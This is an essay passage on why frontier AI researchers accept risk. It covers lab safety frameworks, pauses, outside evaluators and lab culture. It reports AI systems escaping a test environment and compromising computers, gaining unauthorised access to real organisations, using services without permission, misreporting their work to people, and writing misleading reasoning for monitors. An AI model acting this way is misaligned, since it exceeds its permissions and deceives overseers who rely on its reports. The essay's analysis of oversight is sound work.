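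Researchers who stay because they believe someone else will build artificial general intelligence anyway should feel comfortable only if they are easy to replace. The appeal of a hard challenge doesn't depend on being replaceable, and an irreplaceable expert may enjoy the work most of all. In the figures Tech Brew reported, 51% of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence. Yet Sun attributes pay packages of $100 million to how few people can do the work. It is odd for a company to pay so much for someone whose absence would make no difference. A fatalist can reply that the company is paying to build it first, and that somebody would build it at about the same time regardless. That reply is reasonable for a researcher choosing between two labs, but weaker for one deciding whether to leave the field.

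### Belief in the benefits

As the first section's arithmetic showed, enjoyment is far too small a benefit to offset an added 10% chance of extinction for someone who gives every life full weight. Pay is also far too small, but ending disease and poverty might be a large enough benefit.

If researchers are working for the benefits, they should choose the most useful project over the most interesting one, and accept a delay that makes the benefits more likely to arrive safely, even if other people then finish the job. Someone who wants to solve the problem personally would find such a delay hard to accept. Researchers' own statements give good support to the benefits as a motive. It was the most common answer Sun heard, and most researchers in the London survey apparently expected more benefits than risks. But experiments on the affect heuristic found that people judge a technology to be somewhat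 safer when it is described as useful. A researcher may sincerely expect great benefits and, partly for that reason, underestimate the danger.

### Who joins and who stays

Frontier labs might attract people who are already comfortable with risk. If so, their staff should also take more chances with their savings or their health than other AI researchers do, and should have done so before they were hired. Enjoying hard technical problems would not predict either pattern. No known study has tested whether these patterns exist.

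The interviews suggest that belief in the technology and a desire for financial security also draw people to the labs. Participants told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" in AI often leave academia for the labs. These believers expect more from the technology than their colleagues do, but they are not necessarily bolder. Sun described young people who want shares as protection against losing their livelihoods. They are being cautious about their own futures, even if their work adds to everyone's danger. A financial adviser to newly rich technology workers described a similar wish for security to Axios.

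Researchers' tolerance for risk also affects who stays at a lab. If everyone who finds the danger intolerable turns down a job or resigns, as Coxon did, the remaining staff will look unusually tolerant of risk even though nobody's judgment has changed. Readers of a survey that questioned lab researchers only once could easily mistake this selection for an effect of the work.

### Two questions nobody has asked together

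No known survey has measured both challenge motivation and risk tolerance in AI researchers. *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (2024) found that 62% of programmers considered their current project highly challenging. The correlation between challenge and motivation was 0.30, close to the 0.35 for the project's importance, so challenge seems to matter even in ordinary programming, where there is little danger. *Optimists at Heart* (2022) reports a survey about why people research AI for games, but it received only 27 responses and warns readers to treat the numbers as anecdotal. Surveys about AI's dangers have not measured challenge as a motive. Pew, for example, asked experts how excited they were about AI in daily life, but not how excited they were by their own research.

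Field and colleagues came closest to covering both motives and worries about risk. They began their interviews by asking participants what had brought them to their research and what motivated them, and later asked how worried they were about its risks. The paper reports the worries but not the motives. The team told participants at the outset that it would delete even the anonymised transcripts once the research was complete, so the answers may no longer exist.

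## Stopping rules and outside checks at AI labs

A lab can limit what its researchers do without knowing what drives them. Just as climbers set a turnaround time before the summit comes into view, a lab can decide in advance what it will require before it trains or releases a model with dangerous abilities. Labs publish such rules in their safety frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that they had reached, or might have reached, a serious threshold, and these cases now show how firmly the rules held.

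### What the frameworks measure and require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) works most like a climber's turnaround time. It defines High and Critical levels of dangerous ability in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. One that reaches Critical needs them during development too, so development has to stop if they aren't ready. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of the company's own safety leaders reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision. A board committee oversees the process.

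OpenAI may loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Under the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, when a model reaches one, the company reviews the written case for the model's safety before releasing the model. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also conducts this review before large-scale use inside the company.

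Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if progress reaches, or is expected to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, as long as automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If models normally improved ninefold a year from computing power and better algorithms combined, the doubled rate would be 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

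Researchers can disagree in good faith about whether a lab has crossed this threshold. To apply it, Anthropic has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

Crossing the threshold mostly commits Anthropic to extra work rather than to stopping. Anthropic promises ambitious security research, searchable logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports reviewed by an outside expert. It recommends that the whole industry do more, including making a strong argument that even a malicious employee could not use the models to cause a catastrophe, but says it cannot promise to meet that standard alone.

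Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If all its competitors at the same level can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until its own case is as strong. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated staff member, approve the risk reports and any plans that depend on them. If they justify going ahead largely by the danger from rivals' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve. Anthropic thus accepts the argument that someone else will build the same technology anyway, but requires more people to approve decisions that rely on it.

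### The promise Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause from its safety policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) explains that the old policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of model ability and committed it to pausing if they were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" when safety work falls behind. Firstpost reported that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

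Anthropic does not seem to have rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy to escape a pause that was already due, since it wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee who led the rewrite had been pushing for it for about a year, which is too long for a sudden impulse. Both details count against likening the rewrite to a climber deciding at one o'clock that the two o'clock turnaround rule no longer applies, despite the resemblance.

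The same employee admitted that Anthropic had let people think it was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Anthropic had always kept the right to release itself from its commitments by revising the policy. On the forum LessWrong, where *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also appeared, a commenter replied that Anthropic employees had never told them the promise depended on what other companies did.

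An earlier revision is a better example of a moved limit. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic said that the few employees capable of stealing a model added little to the dangers the standard addressed. That may well be correct, but Anthropic made the change just before a launch, when the wish to proceed could have influenced its judgment.

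### A threshold met

On 10 November 2026, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company said it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the previous day, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about where the research is heading and the second is about a single model.

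METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A week before that date, Anthropic had narrowed the threshold so that it would not count as met if AI was greatly helping research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, so if it was trying to avoid the threshold, it didn't keep trying for long.

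The declaration's main effect under the policy was to require outside review of any risk report that Anthropic redacts heavily. It did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. One measure planned for this stage, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, was already complete, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. On 2 December Anthropic still listed the July policy as current.

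The policy in force until February also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic promised to pause if the required safeguards weren't ready. The two thresholds are defined differently, so nobody can be sure that the old policy would have halted Anthropic's research in November. But nine months earlier, Anthropic had replaced a rule that might have stopped the research with one that did not. Weaker rules may have the advantage of producing more honest reports, because a company finds it easier to admit crossing a threshold when the admission has few consequences.

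### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in July 2026 after its agents broke out of a test environment and compromised computers at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

The pause seems to have had more to do with the accident than with the framework, which committed OpenAI to stop at the Critical level. Fortune connected the pause with the framework, but it began more than two weeks before OpenAI found that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. Because of that finding, many Astra experiments stopped until they met a stricter security standard, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

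OpenAI carried on with smaller reinforcement learning runs but kept its largest planned run on hold, and that run was still on hold on 26 August. Two days later it began training its next, more powerful model, though this may not have been the run on hold. It released Astra in early September, less than a month after finding that it might be at the Critical level. The framework led OpenAI to add safeguards before continuing, but OpenAI itself set the standard, did the work to meet it and judged the result.

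The Next Web reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that in July OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for its safety framework, calling the move streamlining. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would require those who want to continue a run to justify doing so. OpenAI described full safety cases, like those used in other dangerous industries, as an aspiration.

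One of OpenAI's new rules is much more like a turnaround time than any ability threshold is. Automated monitors watch training runs in which capable models use tools. After the most serious kind of alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to weigh the value of the run against the danger. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing monitored. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

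Someone still needs the authority to stop a run. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests that the old rules were not clear enough.

Anthropic did not announce a similar pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require one. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's admission in July that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. Anthropic said in its defence that it had set up the tests incorrectly, but safeguards should allow for such mistakes.

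### A cancelled release

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in October and might have announced it at a conference the next day (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that tests had found high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the task without checking back. The model gave misleading accounts of what it had and hadn't done, and used outside services without permission.

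OpenAI's decision to cancel the launch was difficult, because people usually find it harder to stop as they near a goal. But the cancellation mainly hurt those who wanted to sell or use the model. The researchers who built it had already seen what it could do and could apply what they had learned to the next one. Someone who wants to know whether an idea works would give up much more by abandoning a half-finished training run than by losing a launch.

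Commercial caution could also explain the decision. A model that misreports its work and acts in customers' apps without permission is a poor product, even if it poses no risk of catastrophe. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe whether a model stayed in the company or went to users, but cancelling a launch protects only against the dangers of public use.

### Models that stay inside the lab

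By November, OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. This account comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some wrote misleading reasoning for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to restrict future models to internal use, and whether to train new ones at all.

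Limiting a model to internal use would take the least away from a fascinated researcher. The lab could say it had shown restraint while its staff kept working with the most interesting systems and used them to build the next ones. But keeping a model inside the company does not contain every danger. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the July incident. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

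The staff's doubts are evidence against the simple theory that exciting results make people feel safe. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and employees close to results like this were alarmed. However, Mills does not say how many of the sources did capabilities research, and worried people had more reason to talk to a reporter. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety. If these employees were right, the main pressure to release models comes from company leaders rather than from researchers' curiosity.

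### Evaluators with access to the labs

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outsiders see more of their work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, comparing them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

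METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the July models, which shows that an evaluator can still contradict a company that gives it close access. But readers may not be able to check such disagreements for themselves. In METR's separate assessment of how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR is allowed to disclose when Anthropic has redacted something and whether its findings depend on the redacted material, so readers can at least know when evidence is missing.

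These evaluators can investigate and publish, but the companies have not said that evaluators can halt a training run. Whereas a guide on Everest could order a client down, an evaluator can only report that a lab has passed its limit and leave the lab's directors, customers or regulators to react.

Evaluators may feel the same thrill in hard technical problems as the researchers they check. Under Anthropic's policy, the outside reviewers of its risk reports must have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there. They also should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income and reputation. Such rules could not easily screen out fascination with the subject, which might make a reviewer hate to lose access to unreleased models. But evaluators earn credit for finding problems rather than for finishing a training run, so their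 curiosity is more likely to help.

The arrangements are also voluntary. Axios reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused AI companies of asking for restraint in public while lobbying against it. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts.

### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines for breaking it. They can change the framework if they publish the new version and explain why. Anthropic addresses the act in a compliance document separate from its better-known voluntary policy, and OpenAI (2026) likewise published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. A company could therefore break a promise in its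 voluntary policy without necessarily breaking the law.

The act bars developers from punishing covered employees who tell the authorities, or suitable people inside the company, that they reasonably believe the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which may leave out many capabilities researchers. California's general whistleblower law covers other staff who report illegal conduct, but training a dangerous model is not necessarily illegal.

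Anthropic's own rules cover more people. Any employee can report a suspected breach of its policy, anonymously or by name, and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. It also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Since February, however, the policy has contained fewer firm commitments, so employees can report fewer things as breaches.

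Several people on Everest in 1996 kept their doubts to themselves. Legal protection helps when someone sees a danger and is afraid to speak, but not when the people involved have sincerely come to believe that the danger is small.

### Drift without thrill-seeking

Organisations can reach that belief without anyone being excited. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and described the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually accept a breach of safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that frontier labs are vulnerable to the same process. They identify four mechanisms and illustrate them with three disasters.

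The *Challenger* disaster illustrates production pressure and false assurance from past success. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA had already delayed the launch several times, and those who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe. Earlier shuttles had come back with eroded seals, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. NASA went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

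Barkett and colleagues' third mechanism is structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Before the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators had become used to dealing with small faults without reporting or analysing them. The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX for the US aviation regulator, and two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

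OpenAI's July incident fits the description of structural secrecy. An internal team noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were. About eight weeks passed between the first observations and the pause.

However, all three of Barkett and colleagues' historical cases ended in disaster. They chose these cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. An organisation may work under pressure and trust its record for decades without killing anyone, and then nobody holds an inquiry. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of normalisation in every industry it examined. If the process is that common, finding it in AI labs does little to show whether a disaster is likely. The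 label "summit fever" has the same problem, since most climbers who reached the top of Everest late came down alive.

Barkett and colleagues suggest telling learning from drift by what leads a lab to revise its rules. New information about safety would indicate learning, and competition would indicate drift. They have not yet run this test, but some recent revisions show what it would involve.

| Date | Change | Direction | Reason the company gave |
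|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI may loosen safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without them | Looser | Rivals |
| May 2025 | Anthropic drops sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Looser | They add little risk |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Looser | Rivals and weak regulation |
| April 2026 | Anthropic lets its trust demand outside reviews | Stricter | None stated |
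| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for AI-accelerated research | Looser | The threshold was hard to define |
| August 2026 | OpenAI extends monitoring and expects staff to pause after unresolved alerts | Stricter | The July incident and Astra's abilities |

Two of the looser rules cite rivals, as one would expect from drift, and the clearest tightening followed an accident, as one would expect from learning. Six hand-picked changes are not enough to decide between the two explanations, and a company's stated reason may not be its real one. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause also does not look much like what Vaughan described, because the people at NASA believed the launch was safe, whereas Anthropic acknowledged the danger and said it was changing its rule because of competition.

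This account doesn't depend on anyone enjoying the work. If a clean record can lower people's estimates of danger and deadlines can loosen their limits, challenge motivation may add little to the explanation. It might still affect how people treat surprises. A reactor operator sees an odd reading as a nuisance to work around, but an AI researcher may find odd behaviour in a model fascinating. Curiosity could lead the researcher to investigate it thoroughly, as Barkett and colleagues recommend, or to keep the run going to see what happens next. OpenAI has not explained why the observations in May went no further, so the incident doesn't help show which response is more common.

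Challenge motivation could also explain differences between people in the same lab. Normalisation does not obviously explain why the most absorbed researchers on a project would see less danger than their bored colleagues, since they all share the same deadlines and record of past success. After an accident, confidence based on a clean record should weaken, but the effect of challenge motivation might not, because the research would be just as interesting.

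The reason people take risks matters less in designing a stopping rule. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the authority to halt a release and keeping them outside the chain of command that is under pressure to ship. They also want labs to require positive evidence of safety before each new stage. These measures would restrain a manager who is eager to see a result as well as one who is worried about a deadline. But if a lab fills its safety team with people who are just as eager to see the next model, making the team independent of the schedule won't remove that excitement.

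## Lab culture: hiring, status, dissent and the choice of problems

A stopping rule does little unless someone in the lab is willing to say that it applies. That willingness depends partly on what colleagues admire, whom the lab hires and how it treats people who object. These informal pressures can make a hard problem more tempting, or give a fascinated researcher reason to hesitate.

### The low status of caution

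Jasmine Sun, who interviewed lab researchers off the record about their motives, discussed status with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026. She said "doomer" had become almost a slur in Silicon Valley for anyone who wanted to slow AI down or regulate it. The word suggested a pessimist with no drive, who would have kept everybody on the farm rather than let the Industrial Revolution happen. In her account, people earned admiration by building something provocative. For example, the startup Mechanize advertised a plan to replace all human labour, and Cluely, another startup, told customers to "cheat on everything".

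Wanting admiration is different from wanting a challenge, but the two desires strengthen each other where the hardest work is also the most admired. Stigma can also distort a decision even when everyone's private judgment is sound. In the first section's invented example, a run with a 3% chance of disaster should not go ahead. If a researcher believes the chance is 3% but tells the meeting 1% to avoid sounding like a doomer, the manager will compare an expected loss of 50 with a benefit of 100 and approve the run.

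Sun thought status mainly influenced young people's choice of career. Few people can build frontier AI, so it matters how many of them go into safety research, and the label puts impressionable newcomers off. Technical safety work carries less of the stigma, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI. If Sun is right, researchers can study how to make the next model safe without losing standing, but may lose some if they ask whether the lab should train it at all.

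Sun was describing a social scene much wider than the labs. The lab researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed said their coworkers regularly discussed dangerous scenarios, and the person who worried about ridicule was a PhD student. Opinion may also have shifted since. On the day Sun spoke, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September, public attention to AI risk surged and chief executives called for a slowdown. Caution is harder to dismiss as a loser's attitude when the heads of the labs express it. No known survey has measured whether researchers now think better of colleagues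 who express caution.

### Famous problems as prizes

Labs also show what they admire through the problems they choose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased version of its Astra model to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, reported the result in *Import AI 467* and called it a big deal. Henry Yuen, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote of the problems, "I feel their importance in my bones".

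A famous open problem has a clear goal, a reputation for difficulty and an answer that experts can check. Clark noted that AI was advancing reliably in fields where solutions are easy to verify. Safety research has few problems like that, because nobody knows how to prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe. A lab that celebrates what it can verify will tend to celebrate new abilities more often than new safeguards, even if its leaders value both equally.

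When a model solves a problem, the lab gets evidence of how capable the model is but learns very little about how it works or what else it might do. A lab that uses famous problems as its benchmark could therefore mistake a more capable model for one it understands better.

Labs can reply that proving a hard theorem is a good test of a model and does no harm in itself. They may also want the publicity. The pursuit of famous problems is therefore evidence of what labs reward, but it isn't evidence that excitement has changed anyone's estimate of danger. Any danger comes from training and running a model capable of such work. OpenAI didn't have to release Astra to win this prize, so a rule that applies only to releases would not make such problems less attractive.

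### Hiring, and the bomb as a warning

Hiring people for their love of hard problems may strengthen the pull of technical challenges within a lab before the recruits start work. No known study compares what frontier labs look for in recruits with how those recruits later judge risk. The best candidates can also choose their employers. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC* that leading AI experts move between firms according to how serious they think a firm is about safety. Over time, this would concentrate the more cautious people in particular labs.

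The number of people from each company who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter, fits that pattern. On the day of publication, a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub (akrolsmir, 2026) showed 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. But Anthropic had already called for a way to pause, and its chief executive signed the letter, so its staff may have felt freer to sign. The counts don't show whether the differences reflect the kind of people each lab hires or what it encourages them to say.

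Some signatories explained why they signed by comparing AI with nuclear physics. On the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI likened AI that builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction". Will Yager of Anthropic wrote that AI, like splitting the atom, could bring immense benefit and immense risk. Both commented in a personal capacity. Yoshua Bengio also drew on nuclear history in his open letter to lab employees that October. In 1946 the United States offered to place the atomic bomb under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first.

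Gao and Bengio drew a lesson about rivals from nuclear history. Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet problems is a warning about scientists' own enthusiasm, which is harder for them to heed. Knowing the remark doesn't seem to protect them much, since Hinton used to paraphrase it to explain why he kept working. Researchers may also find the comparison to nuclear weapons flattering. Many veterans of Los Alamos remembered it as the best time of their lives, and a young researcher who hears that AI is the new atomic bomb learns that the work is both dangerous and among the most important in the world. Nobody seems to have tested which message has more effect.

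### An open letter that executives signed too

The signatories of the July letter wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the following day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

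The letter didn't commit signatories to stopping any work, so a capabilities researcher could sign it and still start a training run without contradicting themselves. Several signatories gave their job as pretraining, so support was not confined to safety teams. Signatories also included Coxon, who resigned six weeks later, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who stayed, so a signature is a poor guide to how much risk someone will accept.

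The letter may still have been useful. Axios compared the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab would prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by carrying on whatever the others do. An open letter can't change those incentives, but it can correct people's beliefs about what their colleagues think. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos on principle, he had to hide his reason from his colleagues. A public list of a thousand names makes it much less likely that researchers will be unaware of their colleagues' concerns.

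Employees took little risk in signing a letter that their own executives supported. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 people on the first day's list withheld their names. Some may have feared consequences at work, and others may have wanted to avoid publicity.

### Robinson's complaint about OpenAI

After resigning from OpenAI, David Robinson criticised the company directly. In three and a half years there, he had helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). In an essay published by The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

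OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and then strengthens its safeguards, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson objected that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted AI labs to learn from nuclear power stations, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Some of those methods would be hard to copy because engineers understand reactors far better than anyone understands a frontier model.

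Capabilities researchers also work by trial and error. This suits small experiments, where a failure wastes only some computing time, and the quick feedback helps make the work absorbing. People who have succeeded this way for years may be slow to see that it is a bad way to learn about failures that harm outsiders. This is speculation, though, and Robinson's complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" points to deadlines rather than fascination. He also described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices.

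OpenAI replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". A spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company was tightening security, working more with outside testers and improving its monitoring, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI had recently done both things it described. It paused training in July after its agents had broken into other computers, which fits Robinson's description of a lab that learns from failure. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, five days before Robinson's essay, is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company found the problem in tests and acted before any customer had the model.

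Robinson had to leave before most people heard his criticism. Employees who stay can use internal reporting channels, but those work best for reporting a breach of a specific rule, and people who complain about haste can seldom point to one. Bot Mutiny also noted a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers over an alleged leak. No known report links this to Robinson's departure, and a company has good reason to protect its secrets. But if staff can't easily tell whether someone was punished for leaking or for dissent, some will probably keep quiet.

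Researchers can also voice doubts freely without changing what their lab does. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher admitted in a New Yorker profile, quoted by Tech Brew (2026), that he often wondered if "maybe we should just stop". His openness suggests that Anthropic's staff can say such things, but the doubt could affect a training run only if someone were responsible for answering it.

### Giving critics a formal role

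Kroll and colleagues, who study what AI developers could learn from past disasters, want organisations to give "curmudgeons" a recognised role in questioning safety claims and tracing plausible paths to failure. An assurance case, a document in which developers make a limited claim about a system's safety and set out the evidence for it, gives these critics something specific to challenge. The organisation names the people who will challenge the claim and decide whether it stands. Kroll and colleagues cite one study in which a sociologist was particularly valuable as the critic. An outsider may also be less likely to share a technical team's fascination with its project.

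In experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue the other side, had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the rest of the group saw it as a formality. Kroll and colleagues conclude that critics need independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* had only partial independence, access and protection, and no influence over the decision.

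An organisation can respond to a correct warning by changing its measurements instead of its plans. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that a rise in interest rates would badly hurt the bank's bonds. The bank then changed core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales tied to rising rates helped set off the run that destroyed the bank. The bankers wanted growth and ended up with a lower estimate of the danger, even though the love of a hard problem played no part.

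Kroll and colleagues think the most important factor is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a concern as decisive. Their best example comes from the engineers who keep large internet services running. Suppose a team promises that its service will be available 99.9% of the time. Over 30 days, that allows about 43 minutes of failure, which the engineers call an error budget. If outages use up the budget, the team delays new features until the service is reliable again. Managers can often overrule this, but the engineers deliberately make it difficult to do so and require a written review afterwards.

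The error budget lets an engineer resist a launch without having to win a new argument each time. But it works partly because the company loses customers when its service fails, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people. The budget also allows some failure, which is reasonable for a website, but Robinson thinks AI labs can no longer accept that.

Kroll and colleagues warn managers not to treat culture as a ready-made fix. Culture affects which objections people feel able to raise, but whether an objection changes anything depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards. They also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself and focus on harms from particular systems in use. They would therefore disagree with Robinson's more alarmed counterparts about what to fear, but their advice about dissent doesn't depend on who is right about that.

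Formal criticism and team training are the most studied ways to influence a lab's culture. Kroll and colleagues cite evidence that some team training can substantially improve safety by helping junior staff challenge senior ones. They caution that studies of diverse teams and of teams whose members can speak without fear have measured productivity and profit more often than safety. No known study has tested any of these measures at a frontier lab or checked whether they change how much risk researchers will accept.

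### Safety as the more interesting problem

A lab could direct researchers' love of hard problems towards safety instead of resisting it. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, admitted that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (getting AI far more capable than people to act as people intend), according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. That is alarming from someone in his role, but it could also attract people who want the hardest problem available. Bengio makes a similar appeal for his nonprofit, LawZero, which he describes as running "our own race".

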